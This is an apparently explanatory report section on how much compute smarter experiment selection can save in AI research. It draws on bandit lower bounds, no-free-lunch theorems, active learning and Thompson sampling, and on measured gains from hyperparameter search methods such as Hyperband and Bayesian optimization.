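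The theorem assumes there are only two kinds of option, each option is independently good with probability α, and repeated trials of an option are independent. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016) restates it for methods that find a heavy coin (a good option) with probability at least 1 − δ, provided α is at most some constant fraction of δ. The bound holds even if the player adapts to earlier results and knows α and the exact probability of heads for each kind of coin.

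A simple method comes close to this minimum. The player flips a coin until tails outnumber heads, then discards it and draws a new one. If heads get far enough ahead, the player declares the coin heavy. Suppose 2% of coins land heads 60% of the time and the rest 40%. At 5% error, the method then takes just under 800 flips on average, about nine-tenths of them on light coins, while the lower bound is about 600. The player discards two-thirds of the heavy coins drawn, many after a single flip, but the method is still efficient because drawing another coin takes no flips. A researcher with plenty of equally promising ideas should likewise give up on each one early, even though this loses some good ones.

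Malloy and colleagues show that a player who flips every coin a fixed number of times needs at least about ln(1/α) times as many flips as one who decides after each flip whether to continue. That factor is roughly 4 when 2% of coins are heavy. Knowing α in advance saves fewer flips. The methods of Jamieson, Haas and Recht require neither α nor the difference in bias between the two kinds of coin, and they increase the number of flips only by logarithmic factors.

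### Which premises hold in research

All of these bounds assume that a trial of one option gives no information about another, so the minimum trial counts for separate ideas add up. Real ideas share components and causes, so a researcher who sees one attention variant fail can often guess which similar ones will fail too. A single run can also test many options at once, as in the halving search for a faulty change described earlier. Yao and colleagues restrict their theorems to independent options and note that other methods exploit information shared between options.

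The best-arm bounds also assume that a method keeps its error rate for every possible set of true gains, including sets that a researcher has good reason to rule out. In *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting*, Jang, Komiyama and Yamazaki (2024) draw the true gains from a known bell-shaped prior and prove that any method with this guarantee needs an infinite number of runs on average. The cause is near-ties. The chance that the top two ideas lie within Δ of each other is proportional to Δ, but separating them takes on the order of 1/Δ² runs. Near-ties therefore contribute at least on the order of 1/Δ to the average, which grows without limit as Δ shrinks.

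A researcher who only has to be right 95% of the time on average across the prior can stop trying to separate the options that are most nearly tied. This makes the average number of trials finite, but Jang and colleagues prove that it must still be at least on the order of *L*²/δ, where *L* measures how common near-ties are and δ is the allowed error rate. Priors do not help in every setting. Jang and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for a large fixed budget of runs, a simple method that ignores the prior comes within a constant factor of the best possible.

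In the coin problem, prior knowledge can raise α. The theorem takes α as given, but a researcher who can tell promising ideas from hopeless ones before running anything can choose from a set with a higher α. *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (Chandrasekaran and Karp, 2012) gives the optimal strategy for a known α. Leaving out constants, the paper's limit on the number of flips this strategy needs has one term for finding a good option, (1 − α)/(α × KL), and another for confirming it, which is proportional to the logarithm of the evidence required. The table applies these terms to a gap of half a noise unit and 5% error.

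| Share of ideas that work | Runs to find a good one | Runs to confirm it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 392 | 55 | 447 |
| 20% | 32 | 35 | 67 |
| 50% | 8 | 24 | 32 |

Raising the hit rate from 2% to 20% cuts the number of runs spent searching for a good idea by a factor of 12, but the number spent on confirmation by only about a third. Confirmation therefore grows from 12% of all runs to just over half. The table assumes every run uses the same compute. In AI labs, confirmation runs are usually larger, so their share of compute would be even higher.

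The researcher's estimate of α has to be right, though. Chandrasekaran and Karp's rule is to stop once the results favor a good idea over a bad one by a certain ratio. For a 5% chance of error, that ratio is 931 to 1 if 2% of ideas work and 76 to 1 if 20% do. A researcher who believes α is 20% when it is really 2% will stop at 76 to 1, and the chosen idea will then have only about a 61% chance of being good.

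The lower bounds also assume that the noise is fixed. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the noise, so a test that is half as noisy needs a quarter as many. A laboratory can reduce the noise by using more test questions, which often takes little compute compared with training. Averaging four runs also halves the noise, but saves nothing because it takes four times as many runs. The bandit model is too optimistic in assuming that each run gives the true value plus random error. A small training run can be systematically wrong about a large one, and repeating it doesn't correct the error.

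The best-arm bounds also assume that the set of options is fixed and that the goal is to find the single best one. But researchers add options by combining ideas or repairing failed ones, and they can often settle for one close to the best. Jang and colleagues give the example of three web designs that retain 90%, 50% and 10% of users. If the middle design retained 89% instead, finding the best would take about 1,600 times as many users, for a gain of only one percentage point in retention. In AI research, two ideas of nearly equal value may both be worth adopting.

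A laboratory still needs many runs to tell a small effect from noise. Kaufmann and colleagues show that deciding which of two particular methods is better, with no initial reason to favor either, takes about 8/Δ² × ln(1/δ) runs for small δ, even if the laboratory can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Here Δ is the difference between the methods in standard deviations of the noise, and δ is the allowed probability of picking the wrong one. At 5% error, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation takes roughly 2,400 runs. A laboratory with good research taste can choose ideas with larger effects, which take fewer runs to confirm, but taste helps less if the remaining improvements to a mature system are mostly small.

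## No-free-lunch theorems, and what prior knowledge can save

Most of the bounds above treat ideas as unrelated, but the amount of compute a researcher can save depends on how strongly the results of different experiments are connected. Every way of choosing experiments is equally good on average if the results have no connection, while a strong enough connection lets a researcher find the right candidate among a million in 20 tests.

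### The theorem for search

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem for search. A searcher has a finite list of candidates, each with a fixed value that a test reveals without noise. A search method is any rule that uses the results so far to pick the next untested candidate. They showed that all methods perform equally well after any given number of tests when performance is measured only by the values found and averaged over every possible assignment of values to candidates.

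An example with three ideas shows why. Each idea either works (1) or fails (0), so there are 2³ = 8 possible worlds. Method A tests the ideas in the order 1, 2, 3. Method B also starts with idea 1, but then tests idea 2 if idea 1 worked and idea 3 if it failed.

| Values of ideas 1, 2, 3 | Results in the order A sees them | Results in the order B sees them |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
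| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The columns for A and B contain the same eight sequences. A is faster if only idea 2 works, and B is faster if only idea 3 works. Across the seven worlds in which at least one idea works, both methods take an average of 11/7 (about 1.6) tests to find a working idea.

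The same is true of every other method. After each result, the worlds that remain possible include every combination of values for the untested ideas, so any untested idea works in exactly half of them. Every method therefore produces each of the eight sequences of results in exactly one world. The argument also holds for longer lists and for more than two possible values.

The theorem can hold even when some worlds are more likely than others. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) cites the exact condition, which Igel and Toussaint proved in 2004: all methods tie if and only if rearranging the values among the candidates never changes a world's probability. For example, if exactly 2 of 100 ideas work, and every pair is equally likely to be the working pair, then finding a working idea takes 101/3, or about 34, tests on average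 in any order. A researcher who knows the exact hit rate still gains nothing by choosing carefully, unless they also know which ideas are more likely to work.

### What the average over all problems means

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that a search method does well to the extent that it suits, or is "aligned" with, the problems that actually occur. He starts from a formula for the chance that a method reaches a given score. For each possible problem, the formula multiplies the probability that the problem occurs by the chance that the method reaches the score on it, and then adds up the products. Wolpert rejects the common reading of the theorem as proof that no search method can be better than random search. He treats the average over all problems as a mathematical tool, not as a belief about the world.

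Wolpert argues that knowing real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible ones doesn't by itself tell anyone which method to use. If we average over all possible distributions of problems, instead of over the problems themselves, the methods tie again. Someone who prefers a method has to argue that the actual distribution favors it.

Wolpert applies a related theorem about prediction to science. The candidates are ways of setting up an experiment, and the values are the results. If one scientist predicts untried experiments better than another in some possible universes, the other does better in the rest, even if all these universes have produced identical data so far. In his example, two professors design search methods, and one has usually done better. Without some assumption about the world, that record is no reason to expect the same professor to do better next time. A laboratory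 that gives more compute to researchers with a good record is assuming that its next ideas will resemble its past ones. That assumption is reasonable for variants of a familiar method, but less so for a new kind of model.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems share a structure that learners can exploit. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Data drawn uniformly at random almost never have a short description, and the chance that a program can shorten a random string by 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million. Real data sets compress far better. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of ordinary data sets, and found that networks designed for images could also learn from tables of advertising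 clicks and airline delays. Both GPT-3 and untrained language models favored simple number sequences over complex ones.

This is good evidence that one kind of learner can predict well in many fields, and therefore that a model could learn from past experiments to predict new ones. But the evidence concerns prediction from data already collected. A searcher also has to decide what to test, and simplicity helps less with that.

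### How much a preference for simplicity saves

Everitt and colleagues replaced the uniform average with one that favors simple worlds, where each additional bit in a world's shortest description halves its probability. They proved that methods then differ in average performance once the list of candidates is long enough, so a free lunch exists. But they also proved that, for every method, the average number of tests needed to find the best candidate still grows in proportion to the length of the list, so no method can outperform random search by more than a constant factor.

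Some problems are simple to describe but hard to solve. Suppose that exactly one of a million candidates works. Describing this pattern takes about 20 bits for the position of the working candidate, plus a fixed number for the rest, while an arbitrary pattern of successes and failures takes about a million bits. A preference for simplicity therefore gives such needle-in-a-haystack problems a fixed share of the total probability, however long the list of candidates. But each failed test rules out only one candidate, so finding the one that works takes about 500,000 tests on average. If these problems have a thousandth of the total probability, they alone add about 500 tests to the average for a million candidates and 500,000 for a billion.

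In the terms used earlier, a simplicity prior gives a bounded saving, though the bound may be enormous. Everitt and colleagues note that the constant in their theorem for computable methods can be on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if describing the method takes 100 bits, in which case the theorem would rule out almost nothing in practice. The average also includes the needle problems in full. A laboratory that gave up after 1,000 tests would fail on nearly all of them, but they are only one problem in a thousand in the example above. The theorem does show that a short description isn't enough to make a search fast, because the results of failed tests also have to point toward the answer.

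### A million candidates in 20 tests

Suppose training is stable at low learning rates and breaks down above some limit, and a researcher wants to find this limit among a million possible values. Testing the values one by one from the bottom takes about 500,000 runs on average. Repeated halving, as in the earlier search for a faulty change, takes only 20 runs, about 25,000 times fewer, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

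Information theory explains why this search differs from the needle search. Identifying one of a million equally likely candidates takes about 20 bits, and a yes-or-no result supplies at most one. A run at the middle value supplies a full bit because both outcomes are equally likely. Testing a single candidate with a one-in-a-million chance of working supplies about 0.00002 bits, because the searcher already knows it will almost certainly fail. Smarter selection cannot make that test more informative. Halving is possible because the learning rates are ordered, so one failure at a given rate rules out every higher rate as well.

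The search can still save a lot of compute when some results are wrong. If 11% of results are wrong, independently of each other, each run supplies at most half a bit and the search needs at least 40 runs instead of 20. The saving is still more than ten-thousandfold if the error rate stays the same throughout the search. But the error rate often rises near the limit, because a learning rate just below it may be almost as likely to fail as one just above it.

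### Choosing which results to see

Research on active learning deals with both complications, weaker structure and noise that is worst where the choice is hardest. A learner has a large supply of unlabeled examples and must find a rule that predicts their labels. In passive learning it receives labels for a random sample, while in active learning it chooses which examples to label. If the examples are possible experiments and the labels are their results, active learning is a form of experiment selection.

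*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) compares how many labels the best passive and active methods need, in the worst case, to reduce the share of wrong predictions to ε. If the rule being learned is a threshold, like the limit on the learning rate, and there is no noise, passive learning needs on the order of 1/ε labels, while active learning needs only on the order of log(1/ε).

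If the rule is an interval, so that only values between two unknown limits work, active learning has almost no advantage in the worst case. The interval may be very narrow, and until the learner has found a point inside it, a failure doesn't show whether to try higher or lower values, so finding that first point is another needle problem. After that, repeated halving quickly locates both limits. Similarly, getting a new research method to work at all may take many attempts, and tuning it afterward far fewer.

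A little prior knowledge can restore the saving. Hanneke and Yang measure difficulty by the star number, the largest number of points for which some rule has, for each point, a rival that differs from it at that point and agrees with it at the others. The learner must check every one of these points to rule out all the rivals. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals of any width. But if the learner knows that the interval covers at least a tenth of the range, the star number is between 20 and 22, and the label count again grows only with log(1/ε). The learner can check evenly spaced points until one falls inside the interval, then find the interval's ends by repeated halving.

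Now suppose the noise is heavy, so that even the best rule is wrong in a share ν of cases, and that these cases may cluster around the limit, where outcomes are close to a coin toss. Passive learning then needs on the order of ν/ε² labels and active learning ν²/ε², where ε is now the error the learner accepts beyond that of the best rule. Active learning can direct its labels to the noisy region, where only a share of about ν of a passive learner's sample falls. But it still has to average out the noise, so it saves a factor of about 1/ν, however precise the answer has to be. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

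| Error accepted | Threshold, no noise | Interval, no noise | Either, if the best rule is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15-fold saving | none | about tenfold |
| 0.1% | 100-fold | none | about tenfold |
| 0.01% | 750-fold | none | about tenfold |

Many cases lie between these extremes. If near-coin-toss outcomes are possible but rare, active learning always has an advantage that grows with the precision required. In one such case, the saving is less than exponential but still unbounded, rising from about tenfold at 1% error to a hundredfold at 0.01%.

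Practical methods show the same dependence on noise. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (Langford and Schapire, 2015) presents a method that works with any kind of rule and any pattern of noise. The main term in its upper limit on labels is 4 × θ × ν × *n*, where θ measures how widely the nearly best rules disagree, ν is the best rule's error rate, and *n* is the number of examples the method sees. If θ is 2, the method may need labels for 80% of the examples when the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, but for only 8% when it is wrong 1% of the time. *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) proves that its method needs exponentially fewer labels under favorable noise but offers little improvement in the worst case. In a test on sorting Reuters news stories into categories, the method did better than passive learning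 with a sixteenth of the queries.

### Testing many ideas at once

Another way to use structure is to test many ideas in one run and then concentrate on the promising ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2011) studies a mathematical version of this, in which at most *k* of *n* possible effects are nonzero. Each measurement returns a weighted sum of all the effects plus random noise, and the squares of the weights sum to at most 1. An experimenter who chooses the weights adaptively can shift them toward effects that seem real.

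Arias-Castro and colleagues proved that finding the real effects first and then measuring only those cannot, in general, reduce the error by a factor of *n*/*k*, where *n* is the number of possible effects and *k* the number of real ones. With a million possible effects and 100 real ones, that factor would be 10,000. Random weights fixed in advance give an average squared error on the order of (*k*/*m*) × ln *n* after *m* measurements, in units of the noise variance. In the worst case, no adaptive scheme can get below about *k*/*m*, up to a constant. Adapting therefore gains at most a factor on the order of ln *n* in that case, which is about 14 for a million effects. The gain is so limited because the real effects in the worst case are so weak that the experimenter uses up all the measurements before locating them.

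The theorem assumes that only a few effects are real, that these have the least convenient size, and that each measurement is a noisy sum of effects with a fixed total weight. Arias-Castro and colleagues emphasize that adaptation can help far more when the real effects are large enough to show up early. The halving search for a faulty change is an example, because the fault breaks the training run. The limit on total weight may not apply to AI research. Under that limit, a measurement that covers a million effects equally can give each a weight of only a thousandth, but a training run that combines 50 changes may show each at full strength if they don't interfere with one another.

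The results also differ if the experimenter measures one candidate at a time and wants to know which effects are real rather than how large they are. Adaptation can then make the required effect strength independent of the number of candidates, but the effects must still be strong enough to find. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (Castro, 2014) assumes a budget that averages one standard measurement per candidate. To identify all the real effects, an adaptive experimenter needs each to be at least about √(2 ln *s*) noise units, where *s* is the number of real effects. With 100 real effects, that is about 3 noise units, whether there are a thousand candidates or a billion. Detecting that some candidates have an effect, without identifying them, requires effects of about 0.2 noise units each, at a combined error rate of 5%. If the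 experimenter fixes all the measurements in advance and real effects are rare, the strength needed for detection grows with √(ln *n*), where *n* is the number of candidates.

### What a prior is worth

So far the searcher has known the structure of the problem but has had no prior belief about which candidate is best. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, quantify the value of such a belief. In Thompson sampling, before each run, the searcher draws one possible version of the world at random, in proportion to its current probability, and runs whichever option is best in that version. The searcher then uses the result to update the probabilities.

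Russo and Van Roy measure performance by regret, the total amount by which the chosen options fall short of what the best option would have earned. They measure the searcher's uncertainty by the entropy of the best option, *H*. The formula is the same as for the gap entropy, the sum of *p* × ln(1/*p*), but *p* is now the probability that an option is the best. A searcher who is certain has an entropy of zero. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret after *T* runs is at most:

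√(Γ × *H* × *T*)

Γ measures how much loss a searcher must accept to learn which option is best. Russo and Van Roy define it as the square of a run's expected loss, divided by the information the run provides about which option is best. If Γ is small, a run can have a large expected loss only if it also provides a lot of this information, and there are only *H* units of it to learn. For unrelated options, Γ is at most half the number of options. If each option's reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features with unknown weights, Γ is at most *d*/2, because each run also provides information about all the other options.

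If a searcher thinks each of 1,000 options is equally likely to be the best, the entropy is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If a better-informed searcher is 90% sure that the best option is one of a particular ten, and considers the options within each group equally likely, the entropy is about 3.1. The table shows how many runs are enough, according to the bound, to reduce the average regret per run to 0.05.

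| Prior | Unrelated options | Options described by 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Vague (entropy 6.9) | 1.4 million runs | 13,800 runs |
| Sharp (entropy 3.1) | 617,000 runs | 6,200 runs |

The sharp prior cuts the number of runs by a factor of 2.2, while the shared features cut it by a factor of 100. A laboratory would gain much more from understanding what makes ideas work than from a good shortlist. But if the searcher is certain of the shortlist and rules out the other 990 options completely, about 4,600 runs are enough even if the ten are unrelated, 300 times fewer than with the vague prior.

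These figures are upper bounds, so the actual regret may be much lower, particularly for the sharp prior over unrelated options, where the bound counts all 1,000 options in full although 990 of them are unlikely to be the best. Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bounds that depend on the prior. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) later introduced the first lower bounds on average regret that depend on how much information the searcher gathers. It also showed that information from an outside source can take the place of some regret, so a searcher who can ask an expert may need fewer trials.

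### What a wrong prior costs

A wrong prior does little harm in a halving search. *Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* (2024) proves that such a search needs at least on the order of *H* + log η tests, where *H* is the entropy of the true distribution and η is the distance between the predicted and true distributions, measured in positions along the list. Suppose a researcher expects the highest stable learning rate to lie within a band of 1,000 values, but it is 30,000 values away. The error adds on the order of log₂ 30,000, or about 15, tests, because each result shows which direction to search. *Tree Search With Distributional Predictions* (2026) extends the result to branching structures, where the number of tests an error adds also rises with how intricately the tree branches.

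When options are unrelated, testing one doesn't help the searcher correct mistaken beliefs about the others. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) analyzes a simplified case in which the searcher's prior assigns probability *p* to the true reward model. Over *T* trials, the worst-case regret is on the order of √((1 − *p*) × *T*) if the prior is good and √(*T*/*p*) if it is poor. Liu and Li prove that both rates are exact up to constants.

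With 10,000 runs and the constants set to 1, a searcher who assigns 99% prior probability to the truth has a regret of about 10, and one who assigns it 1% has a regret of about 1,000. A searcher with no opinion between two accounts has a regret of about 71 by one formula and 141 by the other. To do better than that, a searcher who is always 99% confident has to be right at least 87% or 94% of the time, depending on the formula. At 80%, the average regret would be 208, so the prior would be worse than none even though it usually favors the right answer.

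More runs don't necessarily correct an error in the prior. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) explains that if the prior gives the best option too small a chance, the searcher seldom tries it and so seldom sees the evidence in its favor. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) bounds the average loss per run by the sum of a term that shrinks as runs accumulate and a term that doesn't, which depends on how far the assumed prior is from the true one. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021), the bound on the total extra loss from a wrong prior grows with the square of the number of runs. Both bounds are only upper limits, but the second allows small errors in the prior to matter a great deal over a long search.

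A laboratory can limit the damage from a wrong prior by ignoring its prior in every other run. If a search guided by the prior would need 1,000 runs to find a working idea and an unguided one would need 100, alternating between them finds one within 200. As long as a success is easy to recognize, a wrong prior then at most doubles the number of runs compared with using no prior. However, alternating also halves the speedup from a good prior.

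### Which case AI research resembles

Both constant and exponential savings are mathematically possible, so the dispute is about how AI research is structured. Parts of it have the structure that halving needs, because researchers can often put learning rates, model sizes and amounts of data in order and use a result at one setting to predict much about nearby settings. New architectures and training methods look more like narrow intervals, because most variants fail and a failure rarely shows which variant would have succeeded. But this may reflect how little researchers understand about why methods work. A better theory could connect ideas that now seem unrelated, so that each result rules out half of them. Arguments that an ideal reasoner would need very few experiments depend on the assumption that such structure exists and can be found.

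However, many of the gains that laboratories now look for are similar in size to the noise between identical runs. For effects that weak, even the best choice of experiments reduces compute by only a limited factor.

The quality of the prior is just as uncertain. A selector trained on a published record in which false successes outnumber real ones could assign high probabilities to the wrong ideas, and would then need more experiments than one that started with a uniform prior.

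## Measured savings from automatic search over training settings

Hyperparameter search is the best-measured part of experiment selection. A program picks values for settings such as the learning rate, trains a model, and uses the score to pick the next values. People fix the settings and their ranges in advance, every trial ends in a comparable score, and researchers can repeat a whole search many times with different methods. They can therefore count how many trials one method needs to match another, which is much harder for choices between research directions.

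### How each method picks the next run

Random search draws a value for every setting independently and ignores earlier results. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) shows how it can still beat a regular grid. Suppose only one of two settings matters and 5% of its range is good. Nine trials on a three-by-three grid test only three values of that setting and have about a 15% chance of finding a good one, while nine random trials test nine values and have a 37% chance.

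Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, the surrogate, to all the earlier results. The surrogate predicts the score of any untried configuration (a combination of settings) and how uncertain that prediction is. It usually predicts similar scores for similar settings, so each result also informs the predictions for nearby configurations. A formula called the acquisition function then ranks the untried configurations. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a configuration would beat the best score so far, with worse results counted as zero. This favors configurations with a good predicted score or a very uncertain one. The program runs the top-ranked configuration, updates the surrogate and repeats.

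Successive halving starts many short runs, drops the worst and trains the survivors for longer. In the version below, a third survive each round.

| Round | Configurations | Passes over the data for each | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 passes, the same as five full runs. Training all 81 configurations to the end would take 6,561, so the saving is about 16-fold. If the survivors continue from where they stopped instead of restarting, the total falls to 297 passes and the saving rises to about 22-fold. The schedule finds the best configuration only if it ranks in the top third after a single pass. A configuration with a low learning rate may start slowly but end up best, and this schedule would discard it in the first round.

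Hyperband protects against this by also running four schedules that start with fewer configurations and train them for longer before dropping any. The most cautious is a random search with five full runs. Together, the five schedules try 128 configurations with the compute of 21 full runs, which reduces the saving to about sixfold.

### What the comparisons found

In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) tuned eight settings of a small image-recognition network on three data sets. They gave each search method enough compute for 50 full training runs and repeated every search ten times. Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search.

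The team also ran random search with twice the budget. A method that can't beat it saves less than a factor of two. On the image data sets, only Hyperband and a Bayesian method with early stopping consistently did. In another test, with 110 settings and 117 data sets, random search with twice the budget ranked above every other method on average. Many of those models trained in seconds, so stopping them early saved little.

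A 2020 contest produced much larger factors. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) describes how 65 teams submitted search programs, which the organizers ran on 60 hidden tuning problems with 128 trials each. A score of 0 meant doing no better than one random guess, and 100 meant always finding the best known configuration. Random search scored 75.8. The organizers then calculated how many random trials would be needed to match each program.

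| Program | Score after 128 trials | Random trials needed to match it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTuner, default settings | 76.9 | 156 | 1.2 |
| Hyperopt, default settings | 82.4 | 477 | 3.7 |
| TuRBO, best of the default packages | 88.9 | 2,756 | 22 |
| Winning team (Huawei Noah's Ark Lab) | 93.5 | 15,512 | 121 |

All of the top 20 teams used a surrogate model.

The best recent controlled comparison tests a prior learned from other tasks. In *Beyond Foundation Models*, Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026) tuned models that make predictions from tabular data. For each kind of model, they trained 4,000 random configurations on each of 4,000 artificial data sets and selected 200 that did well as a group. A user with a new data set trains only those 200 and keeps the one that scores best on held-out validation data. On 51 real data sets, this gave better average results than a random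 search over 4,000 configurations, which trains 20 times as many models.

The factor of 20 understates the advantage in one way, because random search never caught up. Its results were best with 500 to 750 configurations, then got slightly worse because of the winner's curse. But the improvement was modest. In a smaller version of the experiment, 25 selected configurations of LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees, beat 25 random ones in about 64% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

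Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran a test closer to the work of an AI lab. They tuned 14 settings of the small language model in Karpathy's autoresearch, giving each method 24 hours of five-minute runs on one chip, with three seeds. Random search lowered the loss from 0.991 with the original settings to 0.987. TPE, a form of Bayesian optimization, lowered it to 0.977, almost four times the improvement. TPE did better partly because 11% of its trials ran out of memory and crashed, compared with 56% of the random trials.

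### Why the factors range from 1 to over 200

Much of the variation comes from the target score. Random search improves slowly late in a search. In the 2020 contest, it needed about 16 times as many trials to halve its distance from a perfect score, so small differences in score near the top produce large differences in the factor. The runner-up, a team from NVIDIA, scored 0.6 points less than the winner, but its factor was 94, compared with the winner's 121.

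The factor also depends on how much weight the score gives to bad runs. NVIDIA's program took half its suggestions from TuRBO and half from another package. This raised the factor from 22 for TuRBO alone to 94, although TuRBO alone had a slightly higher median score. The combination helped mostly on runs where TuRBO made little progress, and these affect the average far more than the median. A laboratory that can spot a failed search and restart it would gain less from the combination than the increase from 22 to 94 implies.

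The baseline matters just as much. The contest's random search already used some expert knowledge, such as drawing learning rates on a logarithmic scale, and a cruder version would have made every factor larger. Measured in equivalent random trials, the winner was only 5.6 times as efficient as a stronger baseline, TuRBO with its default settings.

The possible saving also rises with the number of settings. Suppose a configuration is good only if every setting is in the right third of its range. With three settings, one random configuration in 27 is good, and with eight, one in 6,561. A program that could find the right third for each setting separately would need about 9 trials with three settings, a threefold saving, and about 24 with eight, a saving of about 270-fold. In practice, Li and colleagues measured a sixfold speedup for Hyperband on a problem with three settings and more than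 20-fold on one with eight. But settings often interact, so they can't always be searched separately, and standard Bayesian methods do little better than random search when there are very many settings.

Most headline factors also exclude the compute used to build the prior. In a second round of the 2020 contest, the organizers revealed the names of the settings, so that programs could start from configurations that had worked on similar problems. One team's factor rose from 81 to 219, not counting the compute used to solve the earlier problems. *Pre-training helps Bayesian optimization too* (2022) describes a related technique that, before the new search begins, fits the surrogate to results from earlier tuning tasks, which also took compute to produce.

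Chistyakov and colleagues report that the 16 million training runs behind their prior took 300 to 400 hours on an A100, a data-center chip, for each kind of model. Going by their figures for LightGBM, tuning on an average data set takes about 1 chip-hour for 200 configurations and 20 for 4,000. If the prior cuts the search from 4,000 configurations to 200, it would save the 300 hours used to build it after about 16 data sets. But a sensible user of random search would stop at around 600 configurations, where its results were best, which takes only about 3 hours. Against that shorter search, the prior would need about 150 data sets to save as much compute as it used. A new kind of model or a new list of settings requires a new prior, so a laboratory that keeps changing its models may never save that much.

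For large language models, each training run used to build such a prior takes far more compute. *Predictable Scale* (2025) gives a rule that predicts the best learning rate from model size and the amount of training data, and the best batch size (how much data the model processes per step) mainly from the amount of data. Such a rule can replace most of the search over those two settings. But mapping the two settings for a single 1-billion-parameter model took 120 full training runs, about as much compute as training one model with 11 times the parameters on 11 times the data.

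### Does the saving grow with the budget?

When the set of configurations is fixed, search methods' final scores tend to converge as budgets grow, because any method that keps trying new configurations eventually gets close to the best one. *BOHB* (2018) notes that Hyperband's advantage over random search typically diminishes with large budgets, since Hyperband also draws its configurations at random. In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, no method improved meaningfully after about 300 trials. *ICICLE* (2026) compares programs that predict a training run's final result from its early results. Two of them came so close to the best possible result that the benchmarks could barely distinguish them.

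However, the number of random trials needed to match a good method can keep rising. The hundredth random trial has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and the ten-thousandth has a 1 in 10,000 chance. On average, the first 100 trials set about five new records, and the next 9,900 set fewer than five more. A method's speedup over random search, measured in trials, can therefore keep growing while the improvement in results hardly changes.

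Learned priors also show diminishing returns. In Chistyakov and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of candidate configurations added roughly the same amount to the win rate each time. The win rate was still rising at 4,000 candidates, but steady improvement required exponentially more compute.

Early stopping is different, because its maximum saving grows with the length of a full run. If a full run is *R* times as long as the shortest useful one, and a third of the configurations survive each round, the maximum is:

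*R* / (log₃ *R* + 1)

The maximum speedup is 16 for *R* = 81 and 104 for *R* = 729, assuming compute is proportional to run length. Li and colleagues calculated a maximum of about 50 for their experiments and measured speedups between 6 and 70. The speedup of 70 was for a model whose training time rose with the square of the amount of data, so short runs took a smaller fraction of the time of a full run. AI labs' largest runs are many times longer than their smallest, so the formula gives them a very large maximum saving. Achieving it requires small runs to rank ideas correctly, and in the Tencent retest they did not do so for the best changes.

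None of these studies tests whether savings compound, because the models being tuned did not go on to improve the search. The nearest evidence comes from Ferreira and colleagues' hybrid, in which a language model proposes about 30% of the trials and a conventional algorithm proposes the rest. The hybrid reached almost the same loss, about 0.976, with small models of 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, so a 34-fold increase in size made no clear difference. With Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, it reached 0.974, so a much better model did select somewhat better experiments.

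### Searching a menu that people wrote

In all but one of these comparisons, people had already decided which options the program could try, and sometimes they chose badly. Among the neural network configurations that Chistyakov and colleagues selected, 45% had one of the learning rates in the lowest tenth of the values sampled. The best values may well lie below the permitted range, where the program could not search.

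People also choose what the search optimizes. In *BBOmix*, Thale-Bombien, Ewald and colleagues (2026) trained models to compress biological data. They measured how accurately each model reconstructed the data and how useful its compressed version was for tasks such as identifying cell types. The configurations with the lowest reconstruction error were also among the most useful for most kinds of data, but for one kind of genetic data the two measures were almost unrelated. In that case, a faster search for low error would have saved no compute in finding a useful model.

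The options that tuning studies hold fixed may matter more than the ones they vary. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analyzed experiments in which AI agents designed models to detect collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the differences in performance, and tuning within an architecture explained only 6%. On a second data set, architecture explained 75%. These shares may not hold elsewhere, because they depend heavily on which architectures the agents tried and because Li used an agent system built for this kind of research. Even in these experiments, the agents mostly combined components from a list.

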